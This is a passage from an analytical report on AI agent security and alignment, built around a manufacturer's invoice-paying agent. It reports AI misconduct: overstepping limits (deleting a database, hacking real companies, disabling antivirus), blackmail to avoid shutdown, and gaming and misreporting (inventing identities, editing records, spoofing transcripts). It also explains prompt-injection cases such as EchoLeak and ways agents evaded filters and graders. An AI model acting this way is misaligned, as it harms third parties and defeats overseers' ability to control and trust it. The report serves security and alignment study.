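Matsuoka describes an attack in which planted instructions lie dormant across many agents and then cause coordinated destruction. Experiments and incidents have demonstrated many parts of this sequence, but he found no public case of the full sequence in evidence reviewed through August 5, 2026. For a company with one invoice agent, a single false note in the agent's memory is a more immediate worry, because an attacker only needs to get one email through and wait.

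### Three abilities that are dangerous together

Planted text does little harm if the agent has nothing valuable to misuse. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction in the untrusted content, collect the private data and send it out. The theft fails if any one of the three is missing.

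It's often hard to tell whether an agent has an outward channel. Willison's examples include loading an image from a website and showing the user a link to click, both of which can carry information in the web address. He says vendors have usually responded to reports of data theft by closing the outward channel. This is a sensible way to limit the damage, but the model is still just as likely to follow planted instructions.

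The trifecta concerns stolen data, so it doesn't quite cover a fraudster who wants the invoice agent to send money. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and covers this case as well. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
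- it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change the state of something or communicate externally.

Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three should not operate autonomously and requires human approval or another reliable check. The invoice agent has all three because it reads email from strangers, uses the accounts and sends payments. The manufacturer breaks the rule by letting the agent send payments of up to $10,000 without approval.

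The company could comply in several ways, each with a drawback. It could let the agent read messages only from established suppliers, but a fraudster who had taken over a supplier's mailbox could still reach it. It could cut off the agent's access to the accounts, but then the agent couldn't match invoices with orders. Or it could have a person approve every payment and outgoing message. The agent could still prepare the work, but the company would lose much of the saving in staff time.

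Approval also depends on what the approver sees. If the planted text makes the agent report that somebody confirmed the new bank details by phone, a hurried manager may approve the payment. Meta acknowledges that people may blindly confirm warnings. It also says that the rule supplements least privilege and does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges.

Another difficulty is that Meta counts the three properties within a session, the period in which the agent works from one continuous body of text. An agent that reads no email on Tuesday may still read a note it made on Monday from a fraudster's email. The company should treat such notes as untrustworthy inputs, or the rule will appear to hold when it doesn't.

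### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a way to extract confidential information from Microsoft 365 Copilot with a single email. Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their organization's documents. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) reports that Copilot could draw on the user's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats. The attack, which Aim named EchoLeak, could expose the conversation and anything Copilot had retrieved for it from these sources.

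The attacker needed no account at the employee's organization, and the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot could retrieve the email together with internal documents. Instructions in the email led Copilot to format confidential details in its answer so that the employee's software sent them to an outside server when it displayed the answer.

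Microsoft had installed several defenses, but each missed a variation its designers had not anticipated. A filter for prompt injection missed the email because the researchers had written its instructions as if they were for the human recipient. A second defense removed outside links from answers but did not recognize every link format. A third restricted which websites the display could contact, but one of the permitted Microsoft services forwarded requests to other sites.

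*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that Copilot could not send email on its own. The way the software displayed answers still gave it an outward channel, which someone applying the Rule of Two from a list of its features might have missed. A company that uses the rule has to examine everything that handles an agent's output as well as the tools the agent can call.

Ravia compares the outside email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program to open protected files for it. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem, with Copilot as the deputy. Copilot followed the instructions of the email's sender, who had no right to see the documents, and used the access of the employee, who did.

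Aim reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft deployed a complete fix on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to install anything. Both companies published their accounts on June 11. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's changes included removing the relevant link and image formats from incoming material and adding options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in certain contexts. These options restore a boundary between Copilot and outside content, but they make Copilot less useful because many questions at work concern email from outside.

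There is no evidence that criminals used EchoLeak, and Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of a prompt injection "being weaponized" to steal data from a deployed product. "Weaponized" is too strong a word for a demonstration that researchers reported privately. Willison also lists similar demonstrations against commercial products going back to April 2023. EchoLeak is more plausibly new in that it worked on a major product without the user having to do anything with the malicious message.

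Similar flaws have continued to appear. Willison describes a later demonstration in which the company PromptArmor used a web page containing malicious instructions to make Google's Antigravity coding tool collect credentials and send them out through a browser.

### How often attacks succeed

A single demonstration shows that an attack is possible but gives little evidence of how often it would work. Early tests by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) illustrate that the success rate depends heavily on the attacker. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes CAISI's experiments on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in October 2024. The staff used AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated office, travel, chat and banking tasks in which the agent encounters planted instructions.

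The strongest attack already in the collection succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then developed new attacks against this model, using some of the office tasks and holding out others for testing. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on the held-out tasks. The new attacks also worked in the travel, chat and banking settings, which they weren't designed for. The model is now old, but the result is still a good reason to distrust a security score based only on known attacks.

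*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a much larger test, a public competition that the security company Gray Swan hosted in late 2025 with UK AISI, CAISI and several AI developers as partners. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and 8,648 of them (about 3%) succeeded.

Participants wrote text for a fixed place in an email, file or web page that the agent would read during a harmless task. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent messages, and a fake marketing email is meant to make it mark a message about a contract deadline as read. An attack generally succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and didn't reveal it in its reply. Software checked the action in most scenarios, and a language model graded the reply.

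Attacks succeeded against every model, from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents using tools such as email or shopping services were the most vulnerable overall, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for agents operating a graphical interface and 2.5% for coding agents.

These rates are lower than the rates of harmful action because they count only attempts in which the agent's reply also hid the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but hid the attack in only about half of those. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts. If the manufacturer's agent can send money before anyone reads its summary, the rates of harmful action are the relevant ones, because even an honest summary would come too late to stop the payment.

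Other features of the competition favored the attackers. They could see the whole earlier conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, including details like the identifier of a particular email. A real fraudster would have to find these out or guess. The organizers also disabled extended reasoning on most models and asked vendors to turn off their additional filters. But attackers got only one exchange with the agent, so the competition did not test attacks that develop over several messages. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for attacks in a single exchange, and warn against reading them as the rates a company would see in practice.

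More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the 13 models, scores on a difficult science test were only weakly related to resistance to attack, and the relationship was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% of the time against Kimi. The developer's training methods seemed to matter more. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that such comparisons can help users choose between models.

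Newer models have since replaced many of those in the study. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the competition through August 2026 and a public contest with rewards for attacks on production agents. That contest should better indicate the risk to deployed products, because it targets the agent software people use.

### What repeated attempts add

An attacker can usually try more than once. The earlier calculation for a monitor that lets 1% of attempts through works for any success rate *p* and any number *n* of independent attempts. The probability of at least one success is

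1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 attempts. But the formula behind this estimate does not match the measurements well when it uses an average success rate.

| Test | Average success rate per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, five malicious tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 per attack | Almost 100% | 80% |
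| Dziemian and colleagues, 37 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | About 12,000 in total, or 324 per scenario if evenly spread | 80% of scenarios broken | 35% of scenarios broken |

CAISI's average covered five tasks of very different difficulty, from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. When success rates differ between tasks, putting their average into the formula overstates the effect of repetition. Suppose one task succeeds 90% of the time and another never succeeds. Their average is 45%, for which the formula gives near certainty after 25 attempts. But the attacker would almost certainly succeed at the first task and always fail at the second, for an average of about 50%.

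The competition shows the same pattern. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, although the formula predicts about 30. Part of the gap is because they did not divide their attempts evenly between scenarios. Many attempts were also variations on ideas that did not work, so they were not independent.

The average success rate understates the risk once an attacker finds an attack that works. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again. An attacker who has broken Claude Opus 4.5 once therefore has a much better chance than the average 0.5% when repeating that attack.

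Successful attacks can also be reused against other models and in other scenarios. The researchers took 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where they succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that worked on weaker models seldom worked on stronger ones, and none of the sampled attacks on Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. A company therefore can't assume that its agent is safe just because no attacker has studied that specific agent.

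David C suggests watching for failed tool requests, since attackers will probably have to refine their methods and may leave signs of earlier attempts. This will catch some attackers. But if the manufacturer's agent runs on a model that anyone can buy access to, a fraudster can build a similar agent and practice on it. The failures would then appear in the fraudster's records, and the first email the manufacturer receives might be one that works.

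## What do agents do wrong when nobody is attacking them?

Suppose the manufacturer checks every email, note and add-on behind the wrong $8,000 payment and finds no planted text, which means the agent went wrong on its own. The finance staff still need to know why, because a clearer instruction would prevent some failures of this kind but not others.

### Four causes

An agent that misunderstands its task acts on a false belief about the facts or about what the principal wants. An agent that overreaches understands the task but uses methods or systems that the principal never authorized. In reward hacking, the agent does well on the measure of success without achieving what the measure was meant to track. An agent may also have acquired a goal of its own in training, such as staying in service, and pursue it even when this interferes with the task.

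The best way to separate these four causes is to rerun the task with one thing changed.

| Cause | What the invoice agent might do | What a rerun should reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | Pay a disputed invoice because it takes "clear the backlog" to include disputes | The agent stops once someone corrects the false belief. |
| Overreach | Open a manager's mailbox to look for a missing delivery note | Correcting its facts changes little. A clear or enforced limit stops it. |
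| Reward hacking | Mark difficult invoices as "disputed" so that they no longer count as late | The agent stops when the trick no longer improves its score. |
| An aim of its own | Spoil a trial of the software that would replace it | The behavior persists when it does nothing for the task, and appears in other tasks too. |

Real cases can have more than one cause. For example, an agent under pressure to finish a task may accept whichever interpretation of the facts lets it continue, and so be both mistaken and overreaching.

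Few companies can rerun an incident this way. They usually have logs of the agent's tool requests and, with many models, the reasoning that the model wrote before each request. This reasoning is also text generated by the model, and it can leave out whatever produced the action, so it may not reveal the agent's motives. If investigators question the agent afterwards, its answers are more generated text and may depend on how they phrase the questions.

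### A deleted database and a false police tip

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI agent, which writes software from users' descriptions. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, so the agent was supposed to change nothing without his approval. It still deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. By Lemkin's account on X, the agent then told him that a rollback could not recover the data, but the rollback worked when he tried it.

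When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" after seeing empty results from the database. That explanation is weak evidence of the cause, especially since the agent was wrong about the rollback. The agent may have misjudged what its command would do, or it may have tried to repair the database in a way Lemkin had forbidden.

It is much clearer why the agent was able to delete the database. Replit let it work directly on the live database with permission to delete it, and the freeze was only an instruction in the conversation. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

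In one 2026 case, the agent did nothing its written instructions had forbidden. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, to invent and perform sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, one run reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved killing. The model filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Freedom Bunker's *Claude Calls The Cops* (2026), a hostile account that draws on statements by Anthropic and the police, reports that the instructions prohibited purchases, destructive actions, logins, new accounts and entering personal data, but did not mention submitting forms.

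A spam filter caught the tip before any detective saw it. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later and told the police nine days after that. The company interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing example content for its assignment and was not trying to deceive anyone. If so, the model misunderstood what submitting the form would do. The mistake in permissions was letting the model's browser submit forms to live websites. If the browser could only have read pages, the gap in the instructions would have done no harm.

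The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian-language article based on Bloomberg's reporting, adds that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications through a form on the State Department's website. All were incomplete, and the department did not consider them. Other agents exploited simple software flaws or got around restrictions on publicly available data. OpenAI had earlier reported that its agents made unintended contact with the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The research lab Transluce also recorded agents, which it tentatively linked to OpenAI, making a crude, unsuccessful attack on the Department of Education's website.

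### Irregular's simulated company

Some agents become more dangerous when something blocks them. Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, studied this in *Emergent Cyber Behavior* (March 2026), using a simulated network for a fictional company, MegaCorp. The agents ran on publicly available models and had routine jobs in document research, file backup and social media.

In one experiment, a user asked when the chief executive would step down. The answer was in a wiki document that only administrators could open. A junior agent tried to open it, was denied access and apologized to the lead agent. The lead agent, whose instructions included "Do not take no for an answer!", told it to try again. After further exchanges, the lead agent demanded that the junior agent exploit any vulnerability it could find. The junior agent found a flaw in the wiki's source code, impersonated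 an administrator and reported the answer.

The junior agent's apology correctly described the restriction, so a misunderstanding can't explain what it did. It overreached under pressure from the lead agent. Neither agent's instructions mentioned hacking or security. They stressed the importance of the task and told the lead agent to have its subordinates work around obstacles creatively. Many developers use such instructions to make agents more persistent.

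The other two experiments began with a malicious user, so they are weaker evidence of unprovoked failure. In one, the user asked a backup agent to download a file that contained malware, and antivirus software blocked it. The agent was likely to stop there, but in one run it found an administrator's password in a script and used it to turn off the antivirus protection. In the other, a user demanded a social media post containing login details. The two agents responsible for posts usually refused, but sometimes one persuaded the other, and together they disguised the password so that a leak filter would miss it. However, neither user told the agents how to get past the defenses.

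Irregular does not name the models or publish success rates, so its experiments show that ordinary-looking instructions can lead to hacking, but not how often. It also does not report a comparison with calmer instructions, so the effect of the pushy wording is plausible but unmeasured.

Irregular also has a commercial interest in concluding that standard security products are not enough. It claims that MegaCorp did everything right by conventional standards. That is too favorable, because somebody had left an administrator's password in a folder that the agent could read, which Irregular itself calls a common bad practice. An ordinary security review might have found the password.

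Irregular mentions two cases outside the simulation. In February 2026, according to a Reddit post, a coding agent was trying to stop a web server when a password barrier blocked it, and it found another way to gain full control of the machine. In the other case, a model collected login tokens from its environment, including one it had identified as another user's.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

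All of these agents were still working on tasks users had given them. The best-known evidence that a model might act on its own aims comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), which tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies.

In the main experiment, the model managed a company's email and learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The model's instructions had also given it a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction, so it might have used blackmail to pursue that goal. Anthropic therefore tested versions without the conflict, in which the model faced only replacement, and models still resorted to blackmail.

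Critics objected that the scenario was contrived. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that they had placed the threat and the compromising secret in the same small mailbox and left the model few other ways to prevent the shutdown. A model trained on a lot of fiction might simply have continued the story in the obvious way.

One result makes that objection harder to assess. In a version of the experiment where Claude Opus 4 was asked to consider whether it was in a test, the model chose blackmail in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was a test. If it had merely been playing along with an obvious fiction, it should have chosen blackmail more often when it wrote that it was in a test.

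Later models made the experiment much less informative. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 4.5, in which the company explains why it stopped publishing full results from its expanded set of such scenarios. Claude Haiku 4.5, like Claude Sonnet 4.5 before it, often wrote that it was in a test, and Anthropic suspected that it also recognized the test when it didn't write this. Good behavior in these scenarios was therefore weak evidence of what the model would do in a real emergency.

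Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it affects other alignment tests too. METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and warned that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results.

### Real companies broken into during tests

In the summer of 2026, models attacked real companies while writing that the companies were part of a test. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behavior. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorized access to three organizations. A wider search in August found a fourth case.

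All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises supplied by Irregular, in which the participant breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag in its practice target, then came across a real company with almost the same name. It attacked the company in four separate runs, and in one of them it deleted a user's account.
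- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security vendor's database.
- An unreleased research model lost its target when the practice machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It looked for the target elsewhere and broke into systems belonging to an unrelated company. It stopped when it recognized that the company was real.
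- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It tried to give up seven more times, and in between it broke into a stranger's machine and read someone's personal information.

In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular says its engineers invented a company name for one exercise without realizing that it matched a real web domain. Models from several of its customers then targeted that domain. Irregular argues that the episode shows nothing notable about any particular model, because the site was poorly protected and most leading models could have broken in.

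That explains why the models could break in but not why they did. The Record quotes Zack Korman, the head of an AI security company, calling Irregular's post "full of excuses".

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had written that the systems around them were simulated, and the company accepted that they believed this. In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgment and conceded that it should not have made strong claims about a model's beliefs from its writing alone.

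Its researchers restarted the transcripts at chosen points, changed what the model saw and recorded what it did next. They also showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to other copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly recognized evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

The researchers then added stronger signs that the internet was real, just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing its package. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it acted outside the practice environment in roughly 45% of reruns with or without the extra evidence. This suggests that a false belief was not the whole cause. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped Mythos 5 from publishing the package by its original route.

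Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, had already written that the company was real, and further proof made little difference. It engaged with the company's systems in 69% of reruns without the proof and 67% with it. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced this to 23%, mostly harmless reading, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model seems to have wrongly believed that it had permission, and it raised the issue of authorization in only 1.5% of reruns.

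The research model's behavior suggests that it was under pressure to finish. When Anthropic added an instruction allowing the model to end a broken task without penalty, it gave up in every rerun within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. It may have stopped in the original run by luck, since it stopped within ten turns in only 5.5% of reruns from that point without the instruction.

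Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning that models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. It found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. Under the categories above, the incidents are mostly overreach, mixed with false beliefs that the models had reason to doubt.

Reward hacking is harder to rule out. Taking a flag from the wrong company would earn the point but defeat the purpose of the exercise, and training may have rewarded similar persistence. Anthropic searched its training data and did not find a single root cause. Biased reasoning appeared in some training runs but did not become more common as training went on.

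The company was investigating its own models and relied heavily on other AI models to grade thousands of responses. It has given METR access to the transcripts and its employees for an independent investigation. That investigation is separate from METR's November 5 report on Anthropic's internal research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026).

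### UK AISI's 122 runs

In July 2026, UK AISI tested seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and so that the test would reflect what a real attacker could do. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, in 10 of those runs, in which agents went beyond the scope of the test on the live internet.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. These runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

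In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

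Security staff noticed the activity on July 28 because data was leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They ended all the runs within about an hour. On the day UK AISI published its findings, a second testing organization reported similar cases involving Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

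### How much a misconfigured test explains

The case for blaming the tests is strong. In its prompts, Anthropic told the models to attack, falsely said they were offline, and never listed which systems were in scope. Practice networks often include realistic details, so such details don't prove that a target is real. None of Anthropic's four incidents would have happened if the isolation had worked. UK AISI also made mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think that no solution existed within the intended scope.

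The incidents were also rare. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. After finding its fourth case, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. But these figures probably understate how prone models are to this behavior, because most of those runs never gave a model both an obstacle and a way out.

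Misconfiguration explains only part of this behavior. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company and continued. Mythos 5 acted much the same whether the evidence pointed to a simulation or the real internet. In UK AISI's test, some agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. A network fault also doesn't explain why an agent would tidy up its own record when publicly challenged. UK AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people because it did not think models with alignment training needed that instruction.

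UK AISI cannot say when, or to what extent, the agent recognized that it was dealing with real people. An agent that thinks it is in an exercise may invent identities because it believes it is playing a role. This uncertainty matters less to a security team than to an alignment researcher, because the maintainer received the messages either way.

### Results with safeguards switched off

To measure what the models could do, Anthropic and UK AISI had both turned off the cyber classifiers, which are separate filters that block hacking requests in public products. The models in Anthropic's tests still had their safety training, so the incidents are evidence about how well that training works without the filters.

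Anthropic later ran some of its safeguards on the transcripts. The classifiers that ship with its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three incidents Anthropic studied in depth, and a filter in its coding product would have blocked two of them. So UK AISI's 21% is not the chance that a customer's agent will attack a stranger. Anthropic also considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

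But cyber classifiers are designed to detect hacking. If the invoice agent edits purchase orders to match the invoices, it does so with a tool it has permission to use, and nothing about the request resembles an attack. Replit's agent, a commercial product, deleted a customer's database, and Irregular's agents ran on public models. For failures like these, a company has to rely on the model's judgment and on the permissions it has granted.

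Anthropic found that a reminder to stay within scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came right before the next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since reading it. Those reruns began in transcripts already full of hacking, which may have weakened the reminder, and nobody has demonstrated the same effect in ordinary work. But it may occur there too, so the manufacturer would be unwise to assume that an instruction it gave in the morning will work as well after hundreds of invoices.

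Newer models are not always safer on this point. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, lists failure rates on a test of destructive actions in live systems of 25% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. But the later Mythos 5 did worse than the other models Anthropic tested on recreations of the summer's incidents. In a simulated exercise that could not be solved within its scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Both successors took harmful actions only after writing that their environment was simulated, which was correct in this case.

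## Where do security and alignment overlap, and where do they differ?

The break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case in which weak security and misaligned agents together harmed another company. OpenAI was testing the agents in July 2026, and no outsider told them to attack anyone. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day, after two of its employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning.

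### From a missing file to Hugging Face

OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes. In spring 2026, many of these sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents still needed ordinary software packages. OpenAI therefore let them use a package service that ran on the company's own network and could download packages from the internet. Many agents shared one credential for this service.

The trouble began in training, during tasks unrelated to hacking. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't open. It tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed. On May 12, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note in the service asking other agents to upload it. Others found notes like this one and wrote their own, using the service as a message board. By May 26, agents had also found a way to make the service fetch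 web pages for them.

On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over the package service. They were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent receives a program with a known vulnerability and must exploit it to retrieve a flag. Their activity overloaded the service on July 4, and staff investigating the outage discovered the intrusion. They rebuilt the service, which erased the message board. They also withdrew the shared credential and blocked the route to administrator rights. Testing resumed on July 7.

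A few minutes after midnight on July 8, agents got back on the internet through the rebuilt service. Later that day they started new message boards, and on the main one they wrote messages as folder names. On July 9, they took over a sandbox that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the public. On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

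The attack on Hugging Face's own systems began on July 11, when an agent uploaded a dataset that caused the company's servers to reveal secrets. By the afternoon, agents could run commands on those servers. Hugging Face shut them out on July 13. By then, the agents had run code on 41 of the server processes that handle datasets, gained administrator-level control over parts of the network and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

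Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring software flagged unusual activity from agents attacking OpenAI's own research network. That attack was separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. While investigating, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. OpenAI announced its involvement on July 21.

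METR counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board, where they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, with the filters for hacking requests turned off.

### Two causes for each link

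Each step required both a weakness and an agent inclined to use it. Most of the weaknesses were of three kinds. Incomplete mediation lets some requests reach their target without a proper check, which breaks Anderson's rule that a reference monitor must check every request. Shared writable state is any place where several agents can leave material for one another. Excess privilege is permission beyond what a task needs.

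On the alignment side, OpenAI identified four patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It applied these to the incident as a whole, so matching them to individual links requires some judgment.

| Link | Security cause | Alignment cause |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–13: Agents in training leave notes for one another. | Shared writable state. The shared credential let agents write to the package service. | Persistence when a file was missing, then unauthorized communication |
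| May 26: Agents reach the internet. | Incomplete mediation. The package service had outside access and used it for agents that had none. | Persistence, helped by methods that agents shared on the board |
| June 26: Agents become administrators of the package service. | Excess privilege. A software flaw let agents turn the shared credential into an administrator's. | Persistence, and probably reward hacking |
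| July 8: Agents regain internet access and start a new board. | Incomplete mediation and shared writable state, both in the rebuilt service | Persistence and unauthorized communication |
| July 9: Agents take over a Modal customer's sandbox. | Incomplete mediation. The customer's service did not require a login. | Reward hacking. An agent hoped to find solutions there. |
| July 10: An agent shares 14 Hugging Face credentials. | Exposed third-party credentials, which included permission to upload data | Reward hacking, and a goal adopted from an agent that had asked for credentials |
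| July 11: Hundreds of agents attack Hugging Face's servers. | Incomplete mediation. The servers processed uploaded data without adequate checks. | Reward hacking, and goals adopted from other agents |
| July 11–13: Agents spread through Hugging Face's network. | Excess privilege. Credentials on one server opened many other systems. | Goals adopted from other agents |

The security and alignment causes also affected each other. OpenAI was training the research model while the package service was open to abuse, and agents that got around restrictions sometimes earned a reward for it. In one training task, an agent had to set the time on a social media post to an exact value, but the interface didn't allow this. The agent discovered that its browser had unrestricted rights over the machine, used them to change the time and received a positive score. OpenAI found that such probing became more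 common over one of the model's training runs, as did the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication, such as sharing data with other agents.

When staff rebuilt the package service, they removed a known flaw but did not change the habits that training had reinforced in the agents. OpenAI thinks improvised communication during training probably made the agents more likely to think of a message board in July. If so, a security weakness in training contributed to misalignment in testing, and the misaligned agents then exploited further security weaknesses.

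### The tasks no model had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified vulnerability. That is more than 22%, perhaps because OpenAI's scorer accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it, so agents could have "solved" some impossible tasks by another route.

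The 93% figure may reflect how long agents ran rather than a greater willingness to cheat when tasks were impossible. Agents that couldn't solve their tasks had more time to find the message board, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part the longer they reasoned. Under either explanation, an accepted way to give up would probably have kept many agents off the board. Anthropic's reruns of its own incidents support this, since its research model abandoned a broken task once it had permission to.

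Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could have calculated the right flag for any task and received full marks. But they had read the published paper about the test and believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method. Many agents therefore attacked Hugging Face to get around this check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

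### Where the two investigations differ

OpenAI's technical report describes the attack mainly as an attempt to steal solutions, but METR concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 mainly wanted information about the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Many agents had both motives, and METR did not check the classifications closely.

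OpenAI's shorter account also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scorer, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis. It still matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better would stop an agent that wants to copy them, but not one that already has the answer and wants to make it look legitimate.

The two accounts conflict more seriously over the agents' records. To disguise how they had obtained a flag, some agents developed ways to make a transcript show a different command from the one that had run. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR found altered tool calls in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts OpenAI gave it, or about 7%. All of these were small tests, such as one in which "SPOOFTEST" appeared where the command should have returned "REAL". OpenAI may have meant different logs, but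 anyone working from the transcripts METR received would have read some false entries.

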